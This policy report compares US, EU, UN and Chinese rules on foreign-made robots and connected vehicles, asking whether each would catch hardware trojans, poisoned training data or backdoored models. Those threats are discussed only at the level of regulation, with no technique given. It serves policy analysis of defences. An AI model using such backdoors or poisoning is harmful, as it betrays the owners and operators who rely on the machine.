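According to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, an advanced robotic device is a mobile ground robot that works at a distance from its operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. It must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or data collection. Humanoids, robot dogs, and many robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers meet this definition, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). In August the FCC said that automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around warehouses,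 may count even if they follow fixed paths (Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026)).

The definition excludes connected cars, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial robots. Drones have had their own entry on the list since December 2025. Researchers have demonstrated poisoned models on bench-mounted arms, which would mostly fall outside the robot entry because they don't move around.

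The FCC's notice identifies robots "by place of production, not by entity", so the entry names no robot company and treats a robot made in Germany or Japan like one made in China. Some reports get this scope wrong, such as The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*, whose headline suggests that the rule applies only to China.

Under a test from American procurement law, a robot avoids the "foreign-produced" label if it is manufactured in the United States and domestic components account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components, or 75% from 2029. A robot assembled in Ohio from $10,000 worth of parts, including $7,000 worth of American ones, would pass in 2028 but not in 2029. It could pass in 2028 even if the $3,000 worth of foreign parts included the processor, modem and tilt sensor, which are the parts most worth tampering with.

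The test may be even looser, because procurement law waives the component test for ordinary off-the-shelf products, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. If that waiver applies here, a commercial robot assembled in the United States entirely from foreign parts would count as domestic. K&L Gates, citing FCC guidance, describes the 65% threshold without this exception.

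### Robots already on the market

According to a fact sheet the FCC (2026) issued the same day, the listing applies only to new models. Shops can still import and sell models the FCC had already authorised, and people can keep using the robots they own. The listing doesn't affect purchases by federal agencies.

According to K&L Gates, the agencies justified the listing partly with the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots and a report of a possible backdoor in robot dogs. They also cited a flaw, discovered in early 2026, that exposed camera feeds, microphone audio and maps from thousands of household robots. Any of those models that were already authorised can stay on sale, while a safer successor from the same factory needs approval before it can be sold.

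Without a waiver, the old models would also have become less secure over time. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* explains that rules in force since December 2025 would have barred even minor security patches for listed equipment. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allowed software and firmware updates for already authorised robots until at least 1 January 2029.

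Many of these updates need no filing with the FCC, so makers still decide what to send to their fleets. Hardware changes need a separate waiver. Intel received the first such waiver for robots in October, covering foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

### What an applicant must disclose

A maker that wants an exemption, called a Conditional Approval, must apply to the Department of War by 1 January 2028. Steptoe lists what the application has to contain:

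- a detailed bill of materials, with the country of origin of every component and of the design, software and firmware
- the companies responsible for software updates
- the places of manufacture, assembly and testing, and any part with only one supplier
- owners with 5% or more of the company, the nationality of its directors, and any foreign-government funding or influence
- a dated plan for moving production to the United States.

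This is much more evidence of origin than a buyer normally gets, and it shows who could send a robot a malicious update. But Steptoe's list includes no source code, training-data records, model scan or chip inspection. According to Sidley, the plan must also give figures for hiring, factory floor space and investment, which are irrelevant to whether a robot contains a backdoor.

The Department of War must judge whether a product is a security risk, and it may examine some robots more closely than the form suggests. But Morrison Foerster warns that a maker with a heavily Chinese supply chain is highly unlikely to win approval, whatever else it offers. Such a maker has little reason to open its software to inspectors, because doing so probably wouldn't change the decision.

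### Chips from blacklisted companies

Another FCC rule covers the components inside a device. Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has refused to authorise a device that contains a "logic-bearing" component from a company on the Covered List, if that company could not get authorisation for the same kind of device. Within days it blocked two products containing chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, according to *Covered List Roundup* by the law firm Wiley.

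This rule is more relevant to hardware trojans than the robot entry is, because it can keep out particular chips. But it judges a chip by its maker, so a chip that a rogue engineer altered at an acceptable foundry would pass. Wiley also notes that there is no central list of all the companies whose components trigger the ban, so a robot maker may struggle to tell whether it has complied.

The rule applies only to new applications. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a research institute in Washington, complains that thousands of authorised devices with components from listed companies remain installed across the country.

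The FCC has also proposed requiring hardware and software bills of materials, which would help trace a bad part after someone finds it. According to K&L Gates, the same proposal would let a company import only 40 foreign-produced robots for research and development, down from 4,000. A laboratory needs only one or two robots to take apart, but fewer imports could make new models harder to get for outside researchers, who found the Unitree flaws that the agencies now cite.

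### The connected-vehicle rule

The US Commerce Department issued a separate rule for cars in January 2025, and it took effect that March. The rule applies to products linked to China or Russia, such as software from a company controlled by either country.

| Starting with | What the rule bans if it has a Chinese or Russian link |
|---|---|
| Model year 2027 | Software for the car's outside connections and for automated driving |
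| Model year 2027 | Sales of connected cars by carmakers under Chinese or Russian control, even if they build the cars in the United States |
| Model year 2030 | Connectivity hardware, such as cellular modems |

For automated driving, the rule covers software but not hardware, so a carmaker may still fit a Chinese lidar or camera. The rule's definition of software also excludes firmware, so the rule would not cover the lidar malware that *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* describes. It would not cover a trojan in a brake-pressure sensor either.

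Carmakers and importers file declarations that they comply, based on their own investigations of their suppliers. Commerce had proposed that they also submit bills of materials, but dropped this from the final rule.

Software that existed before 17 March 2026 is exempt, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it after that date. Sidley compared the two rules after the July listing and still gave 2027 and 2030 as the model years in which the bans begin.

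Sidley also notes that Commerce's rule excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), while the FCC's robot entry excludes connected vehicles of any weight. A heavy automated lorry therefore falls under neither. Commerce says it intends to deal with commercial vehicles separately, but Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) points to signs that the administration now prefers the FCC's list to Commerce's supply-chain rules.

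### Two bills called the GUARD Act

Two different proposals in Congress share the name GUARD Act, and neither was law in early December 2026.

The *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026*, or GUARD Act (H.R. 9129, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have security agencies review humanoids and robot dogs made by foreign adversaries, and the FCC would list those that pose an unacceptable risk. *GUARD Act Endorsements*, from the House Select Committee on China, gives backdoors that could be used for spying or remote disruption as an example of such a risk. Representatives John Moolenaar, Jay Obernolte and Jennifer McClellan introduced the bill on 3 June. It had a House hearing in July and was still in committee in early September.

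This bill comes closest of the American measures to requiring an inspection. But if the agencies miss a one-year deadline, the FCC must list all the covered products, according to PolicyRisk's *GUARD Act of 2026*. An agency that wanted a ban could therefore get one by missing the deadline. The July listing has also made the bill much less urgent, because it already keeps new models out, with no review required.

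The second is the Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act, which the House passed on 22 July as section 163 of its annual defence bill. It would stop the Defense Department from buying humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) predicts it will have little practical effect, because the department already faces other purchasing restrictions.

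### Europe and the United Nations

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products with software and a data connection, wherever the manufacturer is. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027 they must also design products securely, sell no products with known exploitable flaws and normally provide security updates for at least five years. They must check the components they buy and keep a software bill of materials.

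These duties would help considerably with the ordinary flaws in today's robots. A manufacturer that ignored researchers for months, as Unitree did over the Bluetooth flaw, would risk a fine. The law is much weaker against planted behaviour, because manufacturers can't report or patch a backdoor that nobody has found. They also assess most products themselves and can keep the bill of materials from the owner.

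The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained models. Those duties don't yet apply to AI in machinery such as robots. Developers also lack a dependable test for backdoors, which no law can provide.

The EU may also adopt rules based on where suppliers come from. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors. Connected and automated vehicles are among the areas of concern. A supplier could count as high-risk because of its home government's power over it, even if nobody had found a fault in its products.

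The EU and many other countries apply UN Regulation 155 to cars. In the EU, it has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. Before a carmaker can sell a model, an approval authority audits how the company manages cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and tests the model to check that the company's protections are in place.

The regulation's list of threats includes parts engineered to enable an attack, a description that fits hardware trojans. Its remedy is for developers to follow good cybersecurity practice. Most carmakers follow the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434, under which engineers rate each possible attack by its feasibility and the harm it could do. They can rate a trojan as severe but very hard to carry out, and then accept the risk. A carmaker can comply with both documents without opening any chips to check for trojans.

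### China's rules

China has its own version of the UN regulation, the mandatory standard GB 44495-2024. It has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and will cover existing types from 2028. It combines an audit of the carmaker with prescribed tests of the car's outside connections, communications, software updates and data protection. The tests make it more concrete than Regulation 155, but they check for weak protection, not altered circuits or poisoned weights.

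The Chinese government also worries about what foreign machines can record. Rules from 2021 require companies to store important data from cars inside China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. The US has much the same concern about robots, but the FCC restricts the machines rather than the data.

Two other Chinese rules matter to foreign buyers. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, so the Chinese government may know about a flaw in a robot before its owner does. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for certain rare-earth magnets used in robots' motors. This gives Beijing influence over foreign robot makers but is unrelated to hidden behaviour.

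### What each rule would catch

| Rule | Main demand | Hardware trojan | Poisoned data or model | Opaque primary computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC robot entry | US production, or approval | Moves the factory but checks no chips | No help | Applicants name who controls updates, but owners learn nothing |
| FCC component rule | No logic chips from named companies | Keeps out some distrusted suppliers | No help | No help |
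| Connected-vehicle rule | No Chinese or Russian link | Connectivity hardware only, from model year 2030 | Covers who supplies driving software, not who supplied its data | Limits who writes the networking software |
| H.R. 9129 (a bill) | A security review, or automatic listing | Depends on the review | Depends on the review | A reviewer might examine the software |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, reporting and updates | Requires checks on suppliers, not on circuits | Little help until somebody finds the backdoor | Gets known flaws fixed, but the owner still can't look |
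| UN Regulation 155 | An audit of risk management | Names the threat, but requires no chip test | Only if the carmaker's own analysis covers it | The authority sees documents that the owner doesn't |
| China's GB 44495 | An audit and set tests | No chip test | No help | Tests connections and updates from outside |

### The case for judging by origin

The best argument for origin rules is that inspection is weak. If a laboratory can't rule out a trojan in a processor and a developer can't show that a model is clean, a government has to decide by other means which suppliers to trust. A supplier's home country is relevant because that country's government can pressure the supplier. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

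Ongoing updates strengthen this argument because a maker can use them to change a robot after it passes inspection. Yutong has commercial reasons not to switch off a city's buses, but they would count for much less if the Chinese government ordered it to do so during a war.

Supporters also argue that acting later would cost more. Robbins (2026), testifying to Congress for the drone and robotics industry association AUVSI, pointed out that one Chinese manufacturer made 96% of the drones detected in US airspace by the time restrictions arrived. Foreign humanoids are not yet so common, so replacing them would cost less. However, some of AUVSI's members would presumably gain from the loss of foreign competitors.

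### The replies

The Chinese government regards such measures as protectionism. When the US proposed the connected-vehicle rule in September 2024, China's foreign ministry accused it of stretching the idea of national security and discriminating against Chinese companies. American commentators partly agree about the economic motive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* supports the listing mainly as a security measure, but also welcomes the protected market it creates for American manufacturers. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Covered List as a tool of "security-driven industrial policy" that works quickly and is hard to undo in court.

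An economic motive helps explain features of the rule that security alone does not, though it doesn't make the security concern false. For example, China's intelligence law can't justify blocking a robot that a Japanese company makes in Japan. Project DISCO, a publication of the technology trade group CCIA, argues that equipment from a close ally doesn't present the same concerns. The agencies also argue that the United States shouldn't depend on foreign factories for important machines. That argument does apply to allies, but it concerns shortages rather than backdoors.

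CCIA (2026) also objects to the cost of the FCC's 2026 listings, which it estimates at $5.3 billion over five years, rising to about $7.7 billion if the agency adopts its proposed rules. CCIA opposes the rules on behalf of its industry, so these estimates may be too high.

Another reply is that what a machine can do matters more than who made it. Ruter's bus tests support this, because the risk they found came from a mobile connection, which a bus from any country could have. A rule based on function would depend on whether an outsider can disable the machine and whether the owner can prevent it. It would apply equally to American robots, and it would also cover careless flaws like the one in the household robots.

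Checking what a system does is harder than checking where it comes from, because somebody has to open the primary computer. A government could combine the two approaches by restricting who controls updates and network connections, where a hostile supplier has the most power, and requiring independent inspection of the rest. The connected-vehicle rule imposes such restrictions for cars but doesn't require independent inspection.

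Origin rules work worst for training data. Sidley observes that the FCC's definition of a robot mentions model weights, but that only hardware determines whether a robot counts as foreign. A company in Ohio could download a free base model and 48 free demonstrations from strangers abroad. Neither would add to its foreign component costs, so its robot would still count as domestic.
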